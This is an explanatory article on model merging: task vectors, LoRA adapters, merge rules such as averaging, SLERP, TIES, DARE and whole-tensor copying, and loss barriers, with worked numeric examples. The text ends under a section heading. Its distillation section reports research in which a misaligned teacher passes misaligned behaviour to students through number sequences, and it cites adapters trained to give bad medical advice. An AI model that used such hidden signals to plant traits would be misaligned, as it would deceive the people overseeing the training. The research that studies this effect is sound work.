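# Model merging and task arithmetic: what a merged model inherits from its parents' weights

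## Copying, fine-tuning and merging

Model merging is the practice of making a new neural network by arithmetic on the stored numbers of existing ones, with no further training. For example, a developer can merge a network specialised in mathematics with one specialised in French to produce a single network of the same size. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts this with an ensemble, in which several models process each query and a program pools their predictions. A merged model takes only as much computation to run as any one of its parents, whereas an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much as one model. Developers have many models to draw on. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing how models descend from one another, records 3,265,679 models on the public repository Hugging Face on 23 November 2026.

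A merge mixes exact copies of its parents' weights, so it can be compared to heredity. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) develops this comparison at length, treating merging as the counterpart of sexual reproduction. How well the comparison holds depends on exactly what passes from parent to offspring, and therefore first on what a model file contains.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

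A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the outputs. A checkpoint is a file containing all the weights at one moment. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, that file is 350 gigabytes.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and costs the most. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions or polite conversations. In merging, the base model is the one from which developers fine-tuned all the models they want to combine. A model already fine-tuned for chat can serve as the base for another round of fine-tuning.

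Suppose a toy network has three weights, and pretraining has left them at 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. One team fine-tunes a copy on arithmetic and ends at 2.4, −1.0 and 0.3. Another fine-tunes a copy on French and ends at 2.0, −0.6 and 0.7. Subtracting the base weights from each result gives the task vectors (0.4, 0, −0.2) for arithmetic and (0, 0.4, 0.2) for French. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding a task vector back to the base gives the fine-tuned model again. Multiplying the vector first by a number called the scaling coefficient can weaken or exaggerate the change.

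The simplest merge averages the weights of its two parents, the arithmetic model and the French model, giving each a share of one half. The merged model's weights are 2.2, −0.8 and 0.5. Only the arithmetic parent had changed the first weight, and the average keeps half of that change. If arithmetic gets worse as a result, this is called dilution, the weakening of a trait when a parent that has it is merged with one that lacks it. The third weight had moved down in one parent and up in the other, and the average returns it to its pretrained value. When one parent's changes damage a trait of the other in this way, it is called interference. Averaging is only one merge rule, or formula for computing the merged model's weights from its parents' weights. Real networks do not respond to their weights in proportion, so half of a change may preserve nearly all of a skill or almost none of it.

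Fine-tuning can alter every weight, so each specialised version of GPT-3 would need another 350-gigabyte file. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by freezing the base model and storing the change separately in compressed form. For a weight matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, about 151 million numbers, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) writes the change as a product BA of two thin matrices. B has 12,288 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 12,288 columns. With the rank r set to 4, the pair holds 98,304 numbers. The network then computes with W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the frozen original. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the base model. With rank 4 and updates to only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the file for a specialised GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

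Such a file is an adapter, in effect a compact task vector. Developers can merge adapters with each other without changing the base model. Hu and colleagues also use "merge" for permanently adding one adapter to its own base, which does not combine different fine-tunes. Adapters are now the usual product of fine-tuning for models that generate text or images, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a survey of Hugging Face.

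### Three ways to pass on a trait

The simplest way to pass on a model is to copy its checkpoint. The copy has exactly the same weights, so it inherits every trait of the original, including those nobody has looked for. A checksum such as SHA-256, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file, can confirm the copy because it changes if even one bit differs.

Most problems with copying a model's weights come from related steps, such as labelling or rounding them. As an example of mislabelling, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the published weights of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, do not match the training checkpoint from which they supposedly came. Many users run a quantized version of a model, in which a program has rounded each weight to fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes a test that repeated this rounding ten times in each of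 16 set-ups. The same program on the same machine always produced the same file, but the same weights and rounding recipe could produce different files on another machine or with another build of the software.

An exact copy of a model can behave slightly differently when it runs on another system. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reviews evidence that the type and number of graphics processors, and the number of queries they handle at once, can change a language model's answers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions varies. In *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five public services offering the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that some diverged much more than others from a reference copy. Heavy rounding or a harmless difference in how a service formats the conversation could explain this.

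Merging copies the parents' weights exactly and then does arithmetic on them, so the merged file can contain values that neither parent had, like the 2.2 and the −0.8 in the toy example. The parents need matching architectures, so that each weight in one file has a counterpart in the other, and in practice they nearly always need a common base as well. The arithmetic adds no error beyond rounding, but it does not ensure that the merged network works. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes how engineers fine-tuned experts for different domains and averaged them with unequal shares. Raising an expert's share usually improved results in its own domain, but the damage in the other domains was "much less predictable", and the engineers searched for good shares using rules of thumb and brute force.

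In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, without using the teacher's weights. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different design, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Because the student learns only from examples of the teacher's behaviour, errors can enter both when the developer samples the outputs and when the student fits them. If the teacher gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times, a sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it, by a formula that Gilestro uses for rare items. Such losses add up over repeated rounds of training. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained a fresh copy on the first one's drawings, and so on. After fifteen generations, the generator drew only one kind. When each generation's training data also included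 about 10% real digits, all thirty kinds survived.

Yet distillation can also transmit traits that the sample does not appear to contain. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to prefer owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a teacher made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning that it gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Students of this teacher, also trained only on numbers, gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, ten times the rate of the controls.

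The owl preference and others like it did not transfer between different base models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights. Within the open-weight families Qwen and Gemma, the effect was inconsistent, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. Shared ancestry, which helps align two models' weights for merging, can therefore also determine whether training one on the other's outputs passes on a hidden trait.

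### Recombination in biology

In genetics, a locus is a position on a chromosome, and an allele is one of the DNA variants that can occupy it. Most animals and plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. When such an organism makes eggs or sperm, the two members of a pair line up and exchange matching stretches. This crossing over makes the chromosome that the organism passes on a patchwork of the two it received. Alleles at neighbouring loci tend to be inherited together because they usually stay on the same stretch, which geneticists call linkage. The allele itself normally passes whole or not at all, which is called particulate inheritance. An older theory, blending inheritance, held that offspring are an average of their parents, and Gilestro takes it as the natural starting point for thinking about averaged models. If a position in a checkpoint corresponds to a locus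 and the number stored there to an allele, the 2.2 in the toy example is a blend, because no exchange of intact alleles would produce it. Gilestro instead treats an item of knowledge as the allele, and on that reading a merged model could still inherit some things whole.

### Traits and retention

A model's traits include capabilities, which are things it can do, such as solving equations, and dispositions, which are tendencies in its behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. The owl experiment shows the difference, because the student could already name an owl and training changed only how often it did.

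Traits also differ in origin. A trained trait is the target of fine-tuning, while an emergent trait is a side effect. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) use adapters that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice, which is the trained trait. The adapters also give misaligned answers to general questions, such as ones about boredom or a dinner party, though nobody trained them to do so. Zhou and Rodolà call this an emergent capability, although broad misalignment is more naturally a disposition. Other authors use "emergent" for abilities that appear as models grow larger, which is a separate and disputed matter.

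To measure how much of a trait survives a merge, one needs the score of a model without the trait, the floor. Usually that is the base model's score. Retention is then

retention = (merged model's score − floor) ÷ (parent's score − floor).

Guessing gives 50% on a yes/no test, so retention is calculated after subtracting 50 points from each score. If the parent scores 90% and the merged model 80%, retention is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Without the subtraction, it would be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, and a merged model that had lost the skill entirely and was guessing would still appear to retain 56% of it. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, leaving out this correction would have inflated retention by about nine points.

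Ilharco and colleagues divide a merged model's accuracy by that of the fine-tuned model, without subtracting the floor. One of their image models averaged 48.3% on eight tasks before fine-tuning and 90.2% after it, so a merged model that kept nothing from fine-tuning could score about 54% by their measure. Retention, which does subtract the floor, is sensitive to small errors when the parent barely beats the floor. If the parent scores 54% on a yes/no test, where the floor is 50%, a one-point error in the merged model's score changes retention by 25 points.

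### From one training run to released models

Weight averaging goes back to optimisation theory of the late 1980s. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) made it practical for deep networks by averaging points along a single training run, which produced more accurate image classifiers with almost no extra computation. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged separate fine-tuning runs from one base. With ViT-G, a large image model, the soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, against 90.78% for the best single fine-tuned version. The work on task vectors, presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, combined models fine-tuned for different tasks. *Model Merging*, a NeurIPS 2025 tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes the same progression from one run to several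 runs on the same data and then to several runs on different data. In 2024 the toolkit MergeKit made the methods accessible to hobbyists, and merged models reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The *Atlas* survey found that by March 2025 merged language models on Hugging Face were often more popular than their parents.

Laboratories have since made merging a routine part of production, often by simply averaging closely related checkpoints. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints of its own pretraining. For *Limite 1B* (2026), developers started three runs from one checkpoint, with different data orders and learning rates, and averaged the results. The average beat all three on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*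 (2026), developers tested 22 merges of checkpoints from one line of training but kept an unmerged checkpoint. Cohere's engineers attempted a more ambitious merge, of separately trained experts, and found that more elaborate merge rules, including task vectors, gave no significant gain over a plain weighted average.

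## Merge rules and the parental values they keep

Besides averaging the parents' weights, a developer can add their changes together, discard some of those changes, or copy whole blocks of weights from one parent. These rules differ in how many of the parents' weight values the merged model keeps.

Comparing a merged weight with the two parents' weights at the same position can show whether its inheritance was particulate or blending. A value that equals only one parent's was inherited whole, while a value between the two is a blend. The merged value can also fall outside the parents' range, or return to the base model's value after both parents had moved away from it. Neither of these outcomes has a counterpart in the old dispute about heredity. Where the parents agree, a matching merged value has survived, but it could have come from either parent.

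The same four weights will serve as an example for every rule.

| | 1st weight | 2nd weight | 3rd weight | 4th weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Task vector A | +0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Task vector B | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Parent A | 1.40 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Parent B | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The first weight changed only in parent A, and the second changed only in parent B. The third moved in opposite directions in the two parents, and the fourth had the same small change in both.

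### Averages, straight and spherical

Averaging multiplies each parent's weights W by that parent's share s and adds the results:

merged = s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + … + sₙWₙ, where the shares add up to 1.

Averaging the two parents in the example equally gives (1.20, −0.35, 0.25, 0.82). The first three values are blends, and the fourth is unchanged because both parents share it. A two-parent average reproduces a parent's value only where the parents agree, and it never falls outside the range between their values. In an equal average of ten models, a change that only one of them made shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

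The same symbol can stand for different parents' shares in different formulas, so its meaning is worth checking in each one. *SimMerge* (2026), a paper on choosing merge rules automatically, uses α for the second parent's share in its averaging formula and for the first parent's share in another formula in the same appendix. The inconsistency has no effect there because α is always one half.

The shares can also vary from weight to weight. Fisher merging computes, at each position,

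merged = (F₁W₁ + … + FₙWₙ) ÷ (F₁ + … + Fₙ),

where F estimates from sample data how strongly a parent's predictions depend on that weight. If the first weight mattered nine times as much to parent A as to parent B, A's share there would be 0.9 and the merged value 1.36. That is still a blend, though one much closer to A. A related rule, RegMean, picks the weights for each layer whose outputs best match those of the parents on the parents' own inputs. Its formula is (ΣXᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ΣXᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ, where Xᵢ holds the inputs that reach the layer in parent i. The matrix products mix positions, so a disagreement about one weight can alter another on which the parents agree.

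Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, comes from computer graphics, where programmers use it to animate rotations. It treats a list of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. The average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the arrows themselves, and *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, a 2024 paper that uses both methods, gives this shrinkage as the reason for preferring SLERP when the arrows nearly oppose each other. SLERP moves along an arc instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between the parents and s is the second parent's share, then

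merged = [sin((1 − s)φ) ÷ sin φ] W₁ + [sin(sφ) ÷ sin φ] W₂.

In the example, the angle between the parents is about 18°, and with equal shares both multipliers are 0.506 instead of 0.5. The result is (1.215, −0.354, 0.253, 0.830). *MedSAMix* (2025), a paper on merging medical image models, gives this version of the formula. *SimMerge* first scales both parents' weight vectors to length one, then scales the result to the parents' average length, which gives (1.207, −0.342, 0.273, 0.840). Both versions change the fourth weight even though it is 0.82 in both parents, and neither result keeps any of the parents' weight values.

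For models fine-tuned from the same base, the difference from a plain average is often tiny, because fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so φ is small. As φ approaches zero, the two multipliers approach 1 − s and s. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports merging a medical model with a chat model both ways, and the two merged models scored within half a point of each other on all six tests.

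SLERP differs more from averaging when a developer applies it to the task vectors instead of the full weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are typically close to right angles with each other. At 90° and equal shares, SLERP multiplies each task vector by 0.71, so the parents' changes are about 41% larger than in an average. In the four-weight example, the task vectors are about 98° apart, each multiplier is 0.76, and the merged weights are (1.304, −0.272, 0.276, 0.830). *Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) reports that SLERP consistently produced a longer merged vector than averaging did, and identifies length as a key factor in the quality of the merge. Part of SLERP's apparent advantage may therefore come from larger scaling coefficients rather than from moving along an arc.

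Basic SLERP merges only two models at a time. A developer with three must merge two of them and then merge the result with the third, and the order affects the final model. If each merge weights its two inputs equally, the model added last has about twice the influence of each of the others.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Task arithmetic starts from the base model's weights W₀ and adds each task vector τ, multiplied by a scaling coefficient λ:

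merged = W₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ, where τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀.

Adding both task vectors with each λ at 1 gives (1.40, −0.20, 0.30, 0.84). The first weight equals parent A's and the second equals parent B's, because full addition reproduces a parent's value wherever only that parent changed the weight. In the third position, the opposing changes partly cancel, so the merged weight falls between the parents' values. In the fourth, addition applies the shared change twice and overshoots both parents.

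Averaging is a special case of this rule. Substituting Wᵢ − W₀ for each task vector gives

merged = (1 − λ₁ − … − λₙ)W₀ + λ₁W₁ + … + λₙWₙ.

If the task vectors' coefficients add up to one, the base model drops out and the merged model is a weighted average of its parents. If they add up to less than one, the merged model keeps some of the base. If they add up to more than one, the base has a negative weight, which is −1 when two task vectors are added in full.

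The same coefficient therefore has different effects in small and large merges. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing candidates on held-out data, and recommended 0.4 when no such data is available. With two parents, a coefficient of 0.4 leaves the base a share of 0.2, and the example becomes (1.16, −0.38, 0.24, 0.816), in which no number matches either parent. With eight parents, the coefficients add up to 3.2, so an identical change in all eight would more than triple, while a change in only one would shrink to 0.4 of its size.

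Other rules in effect choose the coefficients from the geometry of the parents. In Model Stock, as Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe it, the merged model lies on the line between the base and the parents' average:

merged = t × average + (1 − t) × W₀, with t = N cos θ ÷ (1 + (N − 1) cos θ).

N is the number of parents and θ is the average angle between them, measured from the base model. If all the parents moved in the same direction, t is 1 and the rule simply averages them. If they moved at right angles to each other, t is 0 and the rule returns the base model.

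Task arithmetic also allows subtracting a task vector, which gives W₀ − λτ and moves the base away from the fine-tuned model. With λ = 1, subtracting task vector A gives (0.60, −0.50, 0.30, 0.78). Each weight that parent A changed is now the same distance from the base in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the vectors for eight image-recognition tasks, one at a time, from a large image model. Average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size reduced ImageNet accuracy equally but left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

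An analogy combines three task vectors. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should approximate the task vector for D. Ilharco and colleagues used an analogy to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text. The smallest of their three models reached 89.9%, against 88.6% for training on Amazon labels alone and 91.1% for training on Yelp labels. In the four-weight example, τ_B − τ_A is (−0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0). The small change that both vectors share cancels out, so an analogy transfers only the difference between two fine-tuned models.

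### Discarding changes before merging

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule to reduce the dilution and interference that averaging can cause. TIES is named for its three steps: trim, elect sign and merge.

1. Trim. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, ignoring their signs, and reset the rest to zero. Keeping two of the four changes leaves (0.40, 0, −0.10, 0) for A and (0, 0.30, 0.20, 0) for B.
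2. Elect a sign for each weight. Add up the trimmed changes at that position and take the sign of the total. For the third weight the total is −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10, so the elected sign is positive. Size decides this vote: one parent's +0.25 outweighs −0.10 from each of two others.
3. Merge. At each position, average only the changes that have the elected sign, leaving zeros out of the count. This gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0).

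The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base. With λ = 1, the merged weights are (1.40, −0.20, 0.40, 0.80).

Of these four weights, the first has A's exact value, and the second and third have B's. TIES discarded A's change to the third weight, whereas averaging would have blended it with B's. The fourth weight returned to its original value of 0.80, which neither parent has. TIES dropped the change to this weight because it was small in both parents, even though it was the only change on which they fully agreed.

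Where several parents keep a change in the same direction, the merge still averages them, so changes of +0.40 and +0.20 would become +0.30. A coefficient λ other than 1 also rescales every surviving change, so the merged values no longer match a parent's. For use without tuning, Yadav and colleagues suggest keeping the largest 20% of each task vector and setting λ to 1. If the largest changes of two parents fell at unrelated positions, 64% of the merged weights would be the base model's, 32% would come whole from one parent, and at most 4% would be averages. In real models the positions probably overlap more than that. Yadav and colleagues found that trimming a model to its largest 20% of changes made little difference to its performance on its own task, on average over eleven tasks. They tested each model alone, so the result does not show whether small changes shared by several parents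 can be safely removed.

Several formulas are now called TIES. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) keeps the original third step and divides by the number of parents that agree with the elected sign. Hitit and colleagues' version divides by the total number of parents, which halves every surviving change in the example and gives (1.20, −0.35, 0.30, 0.80), where no value matches a parent's. The "TIES-style" rule defined in the appendix of *SimMerge* compares the signs of the weights rather than the signs of the changes. The parents in the example have the same sign at every position, so that rule, with its trimming threshold at zero, would return their plain average. Results for "TIES" from different papers may therefore concern different operations.

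*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The developer then merges the thinned task vectors with another rule, such as task arithmetic or TIES.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the draw keeps A's changes to the first and fourth weights and B's changes to the second and fourth. The thinned vectors are (0.80, 0, 0, 0.04) and (0, 0.60, 0, 0.04), and adding both to the base gives (1.80, 0.10, 0.20, 0.88). The third weight has returned to the base value. The other three lie outside the range of the parents, and the second has changed sign. The result depends on the draw, but over many draws the first weight would average 1.40, the same as in addition without DARE.

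A network can tolerate such distortion because each output of a layer sums the contributions of many weights. Yu and colleagues show that rescaling leaves the expected value of this sum unchanged. The sum still varies around that value from one random draw to the next, and each change contributes a variance of p ÷ (1 − p) times the square of its original contribution. That factor is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. The method should therefore work best when the changes are small, as Yu and colleagues observed. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed weights by no more than 0.002, and dropping 90% of the changes, sometimes even 99%, did little harm. After further pretraining, changes reached about 0.03 and DARE failed. Dropping 10% of the fine-tuned weights, instead of the changes, ruined the model.

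DARE resembles particulate inheritance when the scaling coefficient equals 1 − p, because the coefficient then cancels the rescaling and each surviving change has its original size. The first weight takes one parent's value at random, either 1.40 or 1.00. The third can be 0.10, 0.40, the base value 0.20 or, if both changes survive, 0.30. But this setting amounts to dropping changes without rescaling the rest, and Yu and colleagues found that dropping 30% or 40% of the changes this way made single models noticeably worse. DARE performs well because it enlarges the changes it keeps, which produces values found in neither parent.

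### Taking whole tensors from one parent

A checkpoint stores its weights in named blocks called tensors, for example one matrix of one layer. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool built around MergeKit, explains that MergeKit matches the parents' tensors by name before it applies a merge rule. The surest way to preserve parental values is to copy each tensor whole from one parent, a rule MergeKit calls "passthrough". For each tensor, merged = Wⱼ, where Wⱼ is the tensor from parent j, which the developer chooses in the merge recipe.

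If the four weights in the example form two layers of two weights each, a developer can take the first layer from A and the second from B. The result is (1.40, −0.50, 0.40, 0.82), in which every value comes unchanged from one parent. B's change to the second weight and A's change to the third are lost because each layer is copied whole. This resembles linkage between neighbouring genes, except that the developer chooses where the breaks occur instead of leaving them to chance. The DeepSeek Chimera, a merge of two DeepSeek language models, is a prominent example of inheritance by whole tensors.

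Passthrough can also stack layers into a model deeper than its parents, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging". Goddard and colleagues name Goliath-120b as a popular example. Two layers from A followed by the second layer from B would give a network of six weights, all exact copies, in an arrangement that neither parent has. Even without such stacking, B's second layer, which learned to process the output of B's first layer, receives the output of A's first layer in the merged model. It may therefore not serve the same function as it did in B, even though its weights are exact copies.

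A merge rule that blends all other values sometimes leaves a few of a parent's values unchanged. A language model has a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and parents can have different vocabularies. According to the documentation of Arcee's *mergekit*, if only one model has a certain word fragment, the program copies that model's embedding to the others before merging. Averaging these identical rows then gives the original embedding.

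The table classifies the results for the four-weight example.

| Rule and settings | Merged weights | Values that match a parent | New values | Changes lost entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal shares | 1.20, −0.35, 0.25, 0.82 | 4th (both parents) | 1st, 2nd and 3rd are blends | None |
| SLERP on full weights, equal shares | 1.215, −0.354, 0.253, 0.830 | None | 1st, 2nd and 3rd are blends; 4th exceeds both parents | None |
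| Addition, λ = 1 | 1.40, −0.20, 0.30, 0.84 | 1st (A), 2nd (B) | 3rd is a blend; 4th exceeds both parents | None |
| TIES, two changes kept per parent, λ = 1 | 1.40, −0.20, 0.40, 0.80 | 1st (A), 2nd and 3rd (B) | 4th returns to the base | A's −0.10, both +0.02 |
| DARE with addition, p = 0.5, one draw | 1.80, 0.10, 0.20, 0.88 | None | 1st, 2nd and 4th exceed both parents; 3rd returns to the base | A's −0.10, B's +0.20 |
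| Whole layers, one from each parent | 1.40, −0.50, 0.40, 0.82 | All | None | B's +0.30, A's −0.10 |

### Merging the two factors of an adapter

LoRA adapters complicate the arithmetic, because each file stores a change to the weights as two factors, the thin matrices B and A. (The letters have nothing to do with the two parents above.) Only the product BA affects the model. A developer can average the products of two adapters or average the factors separately, and the results differ:

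average of the products = ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

product of the averages = ½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼B₁A₂ + ¼B₂A₁

Averaging the factors keeps only a quarter of each adapter's own change and adds two cross terms that neither adapter contained. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026), in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, call these terms "chimeric" because each combines factors trained on different datasets.

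A 2×2 matrix is enough to show the effect. The first adapter adds 0.4 to the top left weight, with B₁ = (1, 0) as a column and A₁ = (0.4, 0) as a row. The second adds 0.4 to the bottom right weight, with B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 0.4). Averaging the products adds 0.2 to each of those two weights. Averaging the factors gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2), and their product adds 0.1 to all four weights, including two that neither adapter changed. Reversing the signs of both factors leaves their product unchanged, so two adapters with exactly the same effect on the model could have factors that average to zero.

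The names for these two methods are easy to confuse. *RBLA+*, a 2026 paper on combining adapters, calls averaging the products "Sum-Product" and averaging the factors "Product-Sum". In the PEFT library, described in Hugging Face's post *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the "linear" option mixes the factors and the "svd" option mixes the products. The post also calls the "linear" option task arithmetic, although an adapter's actual task vector is the product.

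The average of two rank-r products can have rank 2r, so it may not fit into an adapter of the original size. The "svd" option compresses the average to a chosen rank, usually losing part of it. A third option, "cat", places the factors of both adapters side by side in a larger adapter, which preserves the weighted sum of the products exactly.

The problem has attracted most attention in federated learning, where several organisations train adapters on private data and a server combines them repeatedly. In *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) average the factors, then add the resulting error (the average of the products minus the product of the averages) to the frozen base model. The sum is then exact and the adapter stays small. With three participants and Llama 3.2 3B, this correction raised average accuracy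 on eight commonsense tests from 83.6% to 86.0%. Another solution is to give all participants the same fixed A and train only B. The average of the products then equals the product of the averages, because ½B₁A + ½B₂A = ½(B₁ + B₂)A, but each adapter has less freedom to learn.

### Exact inputs and new outputs

Computers also round the results of a merge. Developers often store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between 1 and 2. Parent A's first weight of 1.40 becomes 179/128, about 1.398. Its average with 1.00 is 153.5/128, which is halfway between two numbers the format can hold and usually rounds to 154/128, about 1.203. Rounding can also erase a small change. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 1.00 by a single step, a coefficient of 0.4 reduces the change to 0.0031, less than half a step, and the merged weight rounds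 back to 1.00. Most weights in a language model are much closer to zero, where the steps are finer, so rounding usually changes them by less than in these examples. Developers can do the arithmetic at higher precision, but saving the result in a 16-bit format rounds it again.

Merging uses the parents' exact weights and is repeatable. Goddard and colleagues designed MergeKit around short text recipes that other people can run again, and a recipe should give the same weights when the files, settings and software are the same. DARE also needs the same random seed. However, only whole-tensor inheritance guarantees that every value in the merged model matches a parent's. The other rules produce matching values under particular conditions, such as when the parents agree or when only one of them changed the value.

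An average can still preserve more information about the parents than a merge that copies some of their values unchanged. Anyone who has an equal average of two parents and one of those parents can recover the other, up to rounding, by doubling the average and subtracting the known parent. For the first weight, 2 × 1.20 − 1.40 gives parent B's 1.00. The TIES result in the example shares more values with the parents, but someone who had it and one parent could not recover the small changes that trimming removed.

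## When two sets of weights can be combined at all

Any merge rule can combine two checkpoints with matching tensors, but the result may not be a working network. Whether it works depends mostly on the parents' training history. Models fine-tuned from the same base can usually be averaged safely, but averaging models trained from separate random initializations usually produces a network that does no better than guessing, even if both parents perform the same task equally well.

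### The loss barrier

Researchers test a pair of models by averaging them with many different shares and measuring each result. These averages lie on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the error on this line exceeds the error one would expect if it changed evenly from one parent to the other:

barrier = maximum over s of [E(sW₁ + (1 − s)W₂) − (sE(W₁) + (1 − s)E(W₂))]

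E is the error or loss, and s is the first parent's share, from 0 to 1. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the mean of the parents' errors from the highest error on the line, while Song and Zheng subtract the worse parent's error from it. The three definitions agree when the parents have the same error. Suppose the parents have errors of 10% and 20%, and their equal average has an error of 18%, which is the furthest any point on the line rises above the weighted average of the parents' errors. The barrier is then 3 percentage points by the first definition, 5 by the second and 0 by the third.

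Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits the term to Frankle and colleagues, who treated any barrier below two percentage points as zero to allow for noise. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks, but these don't help with averaging weights, because every average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

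A barrier of zero means the merged model has not collapsed, but it can still lose some of a parent's ability. If one parent has a 10% error on French and the other 50%, an average of their weights with a 30% error has a barrier of zero, because 30% is the mean of the parents' errors. The merged model has still lost half of the first parent's advantage over the second.

### Shared training and separate starts

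Frankle and colleagues tested several networks by training two copies of each from the same random weights, on the same images in different random orders, and then averaging the copies' weights. For all but the smallest network, the averaged version did no better than random guessing. For the smallest, which had 266,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits, averaging raised the error by less than one percentage point.

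Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it. After enough shared training, the barrier between the finished copies disappeared. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 3% of its training to reach this point, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers gave the later copies of two networks a full-length training run of their own, and the barriers were the same as before. Identical starting weights were not enough; the copies also had to share the early part of their training.

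Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same contrast in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network twice on each of several new image datasets, including chest X-rays and quick drawings. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned versions, and some averages performed slightly better than either parent. Networks trained on the new images from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both runs began with the same random weights.

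Corresponding layers in the fine-tuned pairs also produced more similar outputs. On the X-ray task, Neyshabur and colleagues scored this similarity from 0 to 1. Fine-tuned pairs scored between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer, while pairs trained from random weights scored below 0.05 in every layer.

Distance between the weights is part of the explanation. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for an equal average:

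error of the average − mean error of the parents ≤ (L ÷ 8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the parents' weights, and L is the greatest curvature of the loss. On one set of photographs, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 193 between the fine-tuned networks and 815 between those trained from random weights. If the curvature is equal, the bound is about 18 times higher for the networks trained from random weights. On the X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, which makes the bound only 1.6 times higher. The barrier appeared there too, so something besides distance must separate these networks.

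*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) cites a study by Juneja and others in which linear mode connectivity sometimes failed even between fine-tuned models. Ainsworth and colleagues also removed the barrier between some separately trained networks by reordering their internal units.

### Swapped units

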